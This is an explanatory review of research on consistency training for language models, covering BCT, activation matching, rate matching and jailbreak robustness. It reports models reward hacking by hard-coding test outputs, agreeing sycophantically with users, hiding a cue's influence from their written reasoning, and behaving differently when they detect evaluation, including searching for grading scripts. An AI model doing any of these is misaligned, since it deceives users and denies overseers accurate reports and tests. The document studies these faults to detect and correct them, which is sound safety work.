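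Consistency training depends on the developer being right that the cue is irrelevant, but a cue such as a user's remark may be correct. Chua and colleagues chose the suggested answer at random, so it was sometimes correct and the model had no reason to learn to contradict the user. Even so, *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) argues that such training doesn't teach a model which cues to follow.

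Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 10,000 examples in which a user suggested an answer, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions. A control model learned to reproduce its own answers to plain prompts. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, each model gave a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. When the cue was "Are you sure?" or the order of two responses, the table shows how often the model changed its answer.

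| Cue | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Wrongly answered example in the prompt | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two responses to compare | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The effect spread unevenly to most of the other cues. The row on response order is the closest to preference training, because the model had to judge which of two responses was better. BCT did no better than the control there. Every comparison presents the responses in some order, so there is no plain prompt whose response the model could imitate.

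Training on cues also did not make the model more consistent across paraphrases. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each test question, and the researchers checked that the correct answer stayed the same. They measured how much the model's answers varied using entropy, which is zero when all ten agree. Entropy was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits after training with either BCT or the control. A developer who wants consistent answers across paraphrases probably has to include paraphrases in the training data.

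Accuracy on plain prompts barely changed, from 62.9% before training to 61.5% after. But on tasks that asked the model to repeat a user's mistakes, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, so the model may have learned to ignore some text it should have followed.

### Matching activations

Irpan and colleagues moved the comparison inside the model with Activation Consistency Training (ACT). As a language model processes a prompt, it keeps a list of numbers for each token, known as the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. ACT trains the model to produce the same numbers under the cued prompt as under the plain one. Its loss is the average, over all layers and matching tokens, of

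‖h(x̃; θ) − h(x; θ₀)‖²

where h is the residual stream at one layer and token, θ stands for the current weights and θ₀ for the frozen weights from before training. If a token had the values 1.0 and 2.0 under the plain prompt and 1.4 and 1.7 under the cued one, the squared distance would be 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. Real lists have thousands of values.

The loss covers only the tokens at the end that both prompts share. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the cue doesn't affect earlier tokens, and the cue's own tokens have no counterpart in the plain prompt. The loss can cover the whole question if the cue comes before it, but only the markers that close the prompt if the cue comes last. Irpan and colleagues first tried to match activations at every position, but this made the model's behaviour diverge.

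An experiment before any training copied activations from the plain prompt into Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, while it processed the cued prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying at a single layer raised the figure to only 65%, which supported applying the loss at every layer. ACT training brought the same model to 64%, well below the 86% from copying.

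### Results on Gemma and Gemini

Irpan and colleagues ran their experiments at Google DeepMind on four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared BCT and ACT with DPO and with fine-tuning on answers from an older model. Their version of DPO needed no human labels because it treated the model's answer to the plain prompt as preferred and the answer to the cued prompt as rejected.

In the first experiment, a user stated a preference for a wrong answer. The first number in each cell is the percentage of questions on which the model avoided that answer. The second is the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, when the prompt didn't include that preference.

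| Model | Untrained | Older answers | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
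| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

BCT and ACT both made the Gemma models much more resistant to the suggestion. On Gemini, which had less room to improve, BCT gained about three points, and ACT's gain was within the margin of error of about one point. DPO was best on the smallest model but left Gemini 13 points worse than no training. The figures come from the best run for each method in a search over learning rates, so differences of a point or two mean little.

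The other experiment used jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model complies. Irpan and colleagues trained only on requests that the model refused when they were plain but answered when they were disguised. The next table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, then the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered, each averaged over two test sets.

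| Model | Untrained | Older answers | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 47 / 83 | not run | 12 / 76 | 19 / 82 | 9 / 80 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 58 / 84 | not run | 8 / 81 | 19 / 85 | 10 / 81 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70 / 94 | 11 / 83 | 22 / 89 | 58 / 95 | 27 / 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66 / 95 | 12 / 77 | 10 / 81 | 48 / 97 | 15 / 91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 / 94 | 13 / 85 | 6 / 74 | 38 / 88 | 6 / 76 |

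BCT stopped far more attacks than ACT, but on Gemini it also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. ACT had little effect on responses to harmless requests, at least on Gemma. These comparisons are imprecise because the harmless test sets contain only 191 prompts in total. Using both losses together on Gemini gave almost the same result as BCT alone. The training data contained no harmless requests that looked suspicious, and Irpan and colleagues expect adding some to reduce unnecessary refusals.

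The filter on the training data is a form of supervision, even though nobody labelled pairs of responses. The researchers decided that refusing was correct and removed the cases where the model answered the plain request. Without that filter, BCT would also have trained the model to comply with some disguised requests.

### Fresh answers and stale ones

Irpan and colleagues argue that a model's own fresh answers are better targets than stored ones, which may follow old guidelines or come from a weaker model. If a developer decides that refusals should give a reason, training on stored curt refusals will still reinforce the old style until someone rewrites them. With BCT, the developer changes how the model responds to plain prompts and then regenerates the targets, so the new style carries over to cued prompts. Irpan and colleagues recommend BCT over ACT partly for this reason, though their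 experiments didn't include a change of guidelines.

The evidence that training on a weaker model's answers does harm is mixed. In the experiment with users' suggestions, fine-tuning Gemini on older answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo cut its MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%. In the jailbreak experiment, older answers from the preceding generation of Gemma or Gemini often worked well. They reduced the attack success rate on Gemma 3 4B to 11%, compared with 27% for BCT, and Gemini answered more harmless requests after training on them than after BCT. MMLU accuracy was 0.5 to 1.6 points lower with older answers than with BCT.

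The damage may therefore depend on how much weaker the older model is. GPT-3.5-Turbo also came from another company and wrote in a different style, so its age may not be the only reason for Gemini's large drop.

### When a model stops mentioning the cue

BCT constrains the whole response, including its reasoning. A plain prompt contains no cue, so the response to it never mentions one. Training on that response therefore makes the model less likely to write a sentence such as "The user suggests B, but the evidence points to A", even though that sentence leads to the right answer. The model could learn to stop mentioning a cue that still affects its answer, which Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) call obfuscation in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*. This would make the model's written reasoning less useful to anyone checking what influenced an answer.

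Chua and colleagues read 1,040 responses that followed a cue to see whether training changed how often models mentioned it. The share that mentioned a user's suggestion fell from 4% before training to 0% after BCT, while the share that mentioned an argument for a wrong answer rose from 4% to 6%. GPT-3.5-Turbo mentioned cues so rarely before training that a large fall was hardly possible.

### Matching how often a behaviour occurs

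Rate matching, the method that Imran and colleagues propose, compares only how often the model chooses the suggested answer. The model answers both prompts many times. Let p be the share of its responses to the cued prompt that choose the suggested answer, and p₀ the share under the plain prompt. Each response to the cued prompt then earns the reward

−(p − p₀)(T − p)

where T is 1 if the response chose the suggested answer and 0 if it didn't. With p = 0.40 and p₀ = 0.05, a response that follows the cue earns −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and one that doesn't earns 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.14. What a response says about the cue makes no difference to its reward.

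The formula comes from minimizing ½(p − p₀)², half the squared gap between the rates, with p₀ held constant. The gradient of p is the average of (T − p)∇log π over sampled responses, so following the policy gradient with this reward lowers that quantity. The target p₀ is computed from the current model, so it can change from one step to the next.

Imran and colleagues compared this with BCT on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-OSS 20B, two open models that reasoned in writing before answering. Both methods trained on prompts containing an argument for a wrong answer. The researchers then tested the models with this cue and five others on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions.

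Both methods significantly reduced how often the trained cue switched the answer to the suggested one, and BCT reduced it more. On the other five cues, the two methods did equally well with Llama. With GPT-OSS, rate matching reduced switching on average, but BCT produced no significant change, mainly because it increased switching when the prompt contained an earlier wrong answer attributed to the model.

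To measure obfuscation, the researchers calculated the share of responses that mentioned the cue, among questions where the cue had switched the answer. BCT substantially reduced this share for both models, on the trained cue and on average across the others. Control training on plain prompts alone left it close to the original level, so the consistency loss caused the reduction. Rate matching caused no significant fall on any of the five other cues, and for GPT-OSS the average across them rose. However, it reduced mentions of the trained cue for GPT-OSS, so it did not fully prevent obfuscation.

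Some switches are due to chance, because the models answered at most a quarter of these questions correctly and may give different answers when asked twice. If BCT removed the real influence of a cue, a larger share of the remaining switches would be accidental, and the model would have no influence to report in those cases, which could look like obfuscation. But this doesn't easily explain the GPT-OSS result, where mentions fell across the five other cues without a significant fall in switching. With Llama, rate matching reduced switching on those cues as much as BCT did, but mentions did not fall significantly. The case for obfuscation is therefore fairly strong on these two models, although the measure counted even indirect references to a cue as mentions.

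Rate matching needed only 64 training questions, but the model had to write 128 responses to each version of each question, or 16,384 in total. BCT used 4,096 training examples, half of them ordinary instructions. Rate matching also needs an automatic way to tell whether a response shows the behaviour, which is easy for multiple-choice answers and harder for open-ended ones.

In principle, the method can work without a plain prompt by pulling the rates under all versions towards their average. For a model that writes a critique before choosing between two responses, this could make its choices agree across rewordings, or across both orders of the responses, without constraining the critique. Imran and colleagues didn't test this, and all their experiments used a plain prompt as the reference.

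### Attention and MLP targets

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried two other internal targets in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. A layer of a language model has an attention block, which sets how much each token draws on earlier ones, and an MLP block, which then processes each token separately. Their MLP loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the block's activations under the two prompts, so it ignores differences in overall size. Their attention loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of attention weights. Both losses are averaged over layers and over the tokens that the two prompts share, and both use the original model's values for the plain prompt.

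The next table gives averages over five open models. The middle columns show how much of the original cue following remained after training, so 100% means no improvement. The last column gives the success rate of harmful requests from the ClearHarm set, which was 35% before training.

| Method | Cue following left, held-out questions | Cue following left, MMLU | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
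| BCT | 78% | 95% | 36% |
| ACT | 4% | 3% | unclear |
| MLP consistency | 19% | 10% | 37% |
| Attention consistency | 2% | 9% | 27% |

The ACT entry is unclear because one table in the paper gives a figure for it and another lists the test as not run. Attention consistency has the best average result on harmful requests, but its effect varies widely between models. It halved the requests' success rate on two Gemma models but raised it from 6% to 27% on Qwen3-4B, which had refused almost everything before training.

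BCT's poor results conflict with those of Chua and colleagues and Irpan and colleagues, who found large reductions in cue following. Gautam and colleagues trained small LoRA matrices for one pass over 4,000 prompts, which may have been too little for BCT to take effect. The table is therefore weak evidence that internal targets are better in general. On a separate benchmark where 50% means no sycophancy, every method lowered the average only from 90% to between 78% and 84%.

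Training for the same response and training for the same activations seem to change a model in different ways. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B with BCT, the distance between its activations on the two prompts grew. Training it with ACT barely reduced BCT's loss. Gautam and colleagues compared how each method changed the same model's activations on average. In a middle layer, the changes from the three internal methods had a cosine similarity of about 0.75 with one another, where 1 means the same direction. BCT's change had a similarity near zero with theirs.

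Internal targets fail when the cue comes after the prompt. An attacker can sometimes write the opening words of the model's response, and the model then tends to write a continuation that fits them. The prompt's activations are the same with or without those words, so, as Gautam and colleagues explain, an internal loss has nothing to correct. Such openings raised compliance with harmful requests by 44 percentage points before training but did not raise it after BCT. For MLP consistency, a table in the paper shows complete success, but the text describes the method as unworkable.

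BCT also did better with long conversations. When a user repeatedly rejected its answers, Gemma 3 27B wrote responses that sounded increasingly distressed. BCT almost eliminated these responses, while all three internal methods made them more common. But BCT also raised the success rate of harmful requests on ClearHarm from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response when a user asks for something dangerous.

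## When agreement strengthens bad behaviour

Consistency training can make a model more willing to help with harmful requests as a side effect. It can also strengthen a fault the model already has. Africa and Mani (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, tested this in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* by training models to misbehave and then applying seven consistency methods to them. Some kinds of misbehaviour became rarer, so the earlier title used in the conference listing, *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment*, fits the results better.

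### Four kinds of induced misbehaviour

Africa and Mani fine-tuned seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to misbehave in four ways.

- Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task. The tests included coding problems that a model could pass by hard-coding the expected outputs.
- Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after narrow training. The models learned to give risky financial advice, then answered questions such as what they would do as ruler of the world.
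- A spurious correlation is a misleading pattern in the training data. In the restaurant reviews used here, only positive reviews mentioned ambiance, and the test reviews reversed the pattern.
- Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's mistake. The models saw about 20 examples in which a user proposed a correct greatest common divisor and the assistant confirmed it. They then often confirmed wrong ones too.

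The five smaller models had five random seeds each and the two 70B models had one each, which makes 27 starting models for each kind of misbehaviour and 108 in all. Most of these went through several consistency methods. The paper reports 602 runs, but its results tables add up to 682, apparently because the 602 figure counts 80 runs for two of the methods together instead of 80 for each.

The methods differ in how they use the prompt.

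| Method | Training target | Change to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Confidence | The answer the model finds most probable, out of three | None |
| Diverse-Decoding | The best of three answers from different decoding procedures, as ranked by another model | None |
| Self-Rewarding | A single answer with the model's own score attached | None |
| Multi-View Consistency | The ordinary answer, if it agrees with at least one answer in another format | Asks for step-by-step reasoning or a structured format |
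| Self-Refinement | The model's revision of its first answer | Adds the first answer and asks for a better one |
| BCT | The response to the plain prompt | Adds a cue |
| ACT | The activations on the plain prompt | Adds a cue |

Self-Confidence and Diverse-Decoding only resample answers to the same prompt. No method paraphrases the question or compares reward gaps on preference pairs, so the results don't directly show what PACMR-DPO would do to a misbehaving model.

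### Which behaviours became rarer

The next table covers the models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The first row gives the average rates of misbehaviour before consistency training. Each cell below it gives the average change in the rate, in percentage points, then the share of runs in which the rate fell.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
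| Starting rate | 76.1% | 18.0% | 40.3% | 77.6% |
| Self-Confidence | −2.8 / 44% | 0.0 / 45% | +2.2 / 28% | +4.2 / 12% |
| Diverse-Decoding | −27.7 / 80% | +0.2 / 38% | −3.9 / 61% | −1.7 / 42% |
| Self-Rewarding | −1.5 / 40% | −1.9 / 68% | −2.7 / 60% | +6.0 / 24% |
| Multi-View Consistency | −2.0 / 44% | −1.4 / 74% | +2.5 / 36% | +4.2 / 20% |
| Self-Refinement | −11.6 / 80% | −5.3 / 76% | +0.1 / 48% | +7.8 / 24% |
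| BCT | −48.5 / 95% | −17.5 / 95% | −13.2 / 70% | +10.0 / 35% |
| ACT | −55.2 / 100% | −17.2 / 95% | +9.5 / 30% | +18.8 / 10% |

Across all runs, including those on the 70B models, emergent misalignment fell in 72% of runs, reward hacking in 63%, reliance on the spurious correlation in 50% and sycophancy in 25%. The five methods that generate labels followed the same pattern as BCT and ACT, but more weakly. With these five alone, reward hacking fell in 58% of the runs on smaller models, which is close enough to half that it could be due to chance. Africa and Mani's significance tests also treat every run as independent, although up to seven runs share a starting model.

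Almost all of the average rise in sycophancy under the label-generating methods came from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no training to follow instructions. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on that model, which made up about a fifth of the runs and so accounted for 4.0 of the 4.2 points in the overall average. On the instruction-tuned version, sycophancy fell by 0.2 points on average.

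Africa and Mani conclude that training on human preferences strongly protects a model from this effect. But the three remaining models averaged a rise of less than half a point, and two of them also appear to be base models. Some models may also have had little room to get worse. A run in which the model agreed with every mistake before and after training counts as one where sycophancy didn't fall, so the low shares in the last column don't mean that sycophancy rose in all the other runs.

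### Possible damage from BCT and ACT

BCT and ACT produced the largest changes, but they may also have damaged the models. The models averaged 25.7% on MMLU after BCT and 28.2% after ACT, where guessing gives 25%. Models trained with the label-generating methods scored about 52%. Another table in the paper implies an average of 37% for those runs, so the exact loss is uncertain. When Irpan and colleagues used the same two methods on ordinary models, MMLU accuracy barely changed.

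A damaged model could appear to hack less, because many of the hacks, such as hard-coding the right outputs, take some skill. It could also appear more sycophantic, because GPT-4o had to label each response as either agreeing with the user's wrong answer or correcting it. A model that can't calculate a greatest common divisor couldn't correct the user's answer. Damage is less likely to explain emergent misalignment, because that test excluded incoherent answers.

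Safety got worse on StrongREJECT, a general test that measures how much a model helps with forbidden requests on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, and scores rose in 489 of 494 runs. One passage in the paper's appendix describes higher scores as safer, but the main text correctly treats them as more harmful. So a method can reduce one kind of misbehaviour while making the model more compliant with harmful requests.

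### Choosing the highest-scoring answer

Africa and Mani also prove when selecting among answers makes misbehaviour more common. Suppose a model writes k independent answers to a prompt and a method keeps the one with the highest score. Let m(s) be the probability that an answer with score s is misaligned. If m(s) never falls as s rises, the selected answer is at least as likely to be misaligned as a single random answer, and raising k never lowers that probability. If m(s) never rises with s, the selected answer is at most as likely to be misaligned as a random one, and raising k never increases that probability.

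The proof rests on the fact that the highest of k scores tends to be higher than a single score S:

P(highest score ≤ t) = P(S ≤ t)ᵏ ≤ P(S ≤ t)

The rate of misalignment after selection is the average of m at the highest score, so choosing from more answers raises the rate if m increases with the score and lowers it if m decreases. For example, suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and m(s) = 0.3 + 0.4s. A random answer is then misaligned 50% of the time. The highest of k scores averages k/(k + 1), so the highest-scoring of three answers is misaligned 60% of the time, and the highest-scoring of sixteen 68%.

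In the experiments, m(s) was mostly flat. For Diverse-Decoding and reward hacking on the instruction-tuned 70B model, it varied only between 47% and 56%. If it changed steadily over that range, choosing the best of three answers would change the share of misaligned labels by little more than two percentage points. Africa and Mani took this as evidence that selection could not explain the much larger changes they saw after training. But the proposition covers only the selected answers, and training could turn a small change in the labels into a larger change in the model.

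They then varied k from 1 to 16 on Llama-3.1-8B with reward hacking. At k = 1 there is nothing to select, yet reward hacking fell by 17.1% with Self-Confidence, 14.6% with Diverse-Decoding and 22.0% with Self-Rewarding. At k = 16 the reductions were smaller, between 7.3% and 9.8%.

Africa and Mani concluded that the main cause was a difference between the distribution of pseudo-labels, Q, and the model's ordinary distribution of answers, P. They define this shift in the training distribution as KL(Q ‖ P), averaged over prompts.

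Some shift of this kind is necessary for training on a model's own answers to have a systematic effect. If the answers come from P itself, the average gradient at the start is

Σ P(y) ∇log P(y) = ∇ Σ P(y) = ∇1 = 0

Self-Confidence at k = 1 breaks this balance only through sampling settings that favour likely words, so its shift should be small. Africa and Mani acknowledge that they do not have a complete causal explanation.

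The runs with different values of k are also weak evidence. The paper gives their starting rate as 22.78%, which is 41 out of 180 responses, and nearly every reported change is a multiple of 1/41. The changes therefore seem to be relative to the starting rate, which would make the largest reduction nine responses, or five percentage points. Two independent samples of 180 responses could differ by almost nine points by chance, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect of selection.

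Another test replaced half of the pseudo-labels. Using answers from the original model, before it had learned to misbehave, increased the average reduction from 19.5% to 39.0%. Using answers from the stronger 70B-Instruct model lowered it from 24.9% to 2.4%. Africa and Mani suggest that the source of the labels matters more than their quality. But the two starting figures differ even though no labels had been replaced in either case, so part of the difference is noise.

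### Training on the most likely answer

A control experiment separated the effect of consistency from the effect of training on the model's own answers. Four models trained on a single answer to each prompt, generated by greedy decoding (taking the most probable token at every step). The answers were not scored, compared or filtered. There were 20 runs for each kind of misbehaviour.

| Misbehaviour | Average change | Runs in which it fell |
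|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −7.1 | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | −0.8 | 80% |
| Spurious correlation | +1.2 | 40% |
| Sycophancy | −0.7 | 30% |

This control reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment without any consistency mechanism, and it did not increase average sycophancy. Africa and Mani infer that training on self-generated answers causes the reductions, and that scoring and selection help strengthen sycophancy.

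The first inference has more support than the second. Multi-View Consistency raised sycophancy by 7.2 points more than the control did on the same models and seeds (p = 0.042), but this result would not remain significant after correcting for testing several methods. The increase under Self-Confidence was just short of significance, and the other increases were not significant. Most of the consistency methods also sampled answers at random, whereas the control used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. Self-Refinement partly avoids this difference because it also begins with a greedy answer, and sycophancy still rose. Selection can't explain the rise under Self-Rewarding in the main experiment, because the model scored only one answer.

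Africa and Mani repeated the experiment with a separate reward model choosing the best answer, as is common in chatbot training. Sycophancy fell in only two of 20 runs, although it rose by just 1.5 points on average. Reward hacking fell by 6.2 points and emergent misalignment by 0.5. The problem therefore doesn't seem to depend on a model judging its own answers.

Their broader explanation is that sycophancy is a single stable habit, while reward hacking is a collection of unstable tricks. Sycophantic answers tended to follow one template of validation and praise. When the 8B and 70B instruction-tuned models were given the same prompts, their answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. But this compares two models, whereas the explanation is about how one model behaves when its prompt or sampling changes. A more direct test would measure how often each fault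 persists after such a change, then check whether that predicts the effect of training.

In the 70B models, reward hacking rose by 23.0 points on average and fell in none of the ten runs. Emergent misalignment fell in all ten, by an average of 22.2 points, while sycophancy rose by 8.2 points. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models hack more coherently, which would make the behaviour stable enough for training to strengthen. This hypothesis needs testing on more models, because there were only two starting models for each fault, with one seed each.

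### Why earlier training reduced sycophancy

Irpan, Turner and colleagues suggested, in a post accompanying their paper, that alignment may sometimes mean giving the same answer across situations rather than exactly the right one. In their experiments, BCT and ACT made most models less sycophantic. Africa and Mani attribute the difference between those results and their own to the starting models. The models in the earlier experiments usually answered plain prompts well, so copying those answers helped. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, so the answers they were trained to copy were often sycophantic too.

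If a model chose a wrong answer on 40% of cued prompts and 60% of plain ones, training it to perfectly copy its behaviour on the plain prompts would raise the cued rate to 60%. The consistency loss can't show whether copying will help or harm, for the same reason that unlabelled pairs fit two opposite sets of preferences equally well.

This explanation doesn't fully account for the BCT and ACT results. In the paper's example, the plain prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and the cued prompt adds the user's claim that it is 14. The response to the plain prompt could be wrong, but it can't be sycophantic in the ordinary sense because the prompt contains no mistake to agree with. Damage to the models therefore remains a plausible alternative. The explanation fits the label-generating methods better when their labelling prompts already include the user's answer.

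A developer needs evidence that the target behaviour is good before training for consistency. Africa and Mani recommend correcting stable faults such as sycophancy first, then testing for misbehaviour again after consistency training, at the model size the developer intends to deploy.

The researchers induced these faults on purpose, and faults that arise in ordinary training may respond differently. Many of the measurements also depend on language models as judges. For emergent misalignment, they rescored 75 runs with five different cut-offs, and the rate fell in at least 96% of runs at every cut-off. In the main experiment, the label-generating methods reduced it in only 61% of runs on the smaller models, so this check may not represent the full set. They also did not test deception, which they expect to be a coherent fault like sycophancy.

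### When a cue should change behaviour

Some added text should change a model's response. If a user asking for a recipe mentions a nut allergy, a model that gives the same answer as before is dangerous. It is particularly hard to decide whether a model should ignore signs that it is being tested.

Models increasingly notice signs that they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes models that searched for grading scripts during tests and reasoned about what the grader wanted. The rate of test awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding it reduced that behaviour. A model may therefore look safer in a test than it is in use. Training the model to behave the same with and without signs of a test seems an obvious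 remedy.

Jannes Elstner, who works on scheming at Apollo Research and co-wrote the rate-matching paper, objects to using BCT for this. A user's mistaken opinion shouldn't affect a factual answer, but a sign of evaluation is true information about the model's situation. BCT would train a model that has noticed the sign to write its reasoning as if it hadn't. The model might then learn a general habit of leaving what it knows about its situation out of its reasoning. Elstner concedes that the distinction isn't clean, since in both cases the developer has decided that a cue shouldn't influence behaviour.

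He describes another way such training could fail. A model might become consistent by treating every training prompt as a possible test. Its outputs would then agree, so the training would have nothing to correct, but the model could still behave differently when it was confident that nobody was testing it.

Elstner suggests applying reinforcement learning only to the final action, so that the model isn't penalised for mentioning the test. Rate matching works this way. Imran and colleagues propose using it for evaluation cues, with behaviour in deployment-like contexts as the target. If a model misbehaved in 2% of tests and 10% of realistic tasks, training would raise the rate in tests to 10%. This deliberately makes the model behave worse in tests so that developers can measure the fault and then correct it with ordinary safety training.

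The proposal only partly answers the objection about hidden reasoning. Imran and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding outcomes can still change the written reasoning indirectly, and that consistent behaviour doesn't mean the model believes it is not being tested. A model might also recognise consistency training and behave consistently only during it. If the original reason for behaving differently in tests remains, consistency training could hide the problem instead of removing it.

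One recommendation for now is to keep a consistency-trained copy alongside the main model without deploying the copy. If the two behave differently on a test, the main model may be responding to signs of evaluation. The difference can't prove this, because consistency training may have changed other behaviour too.
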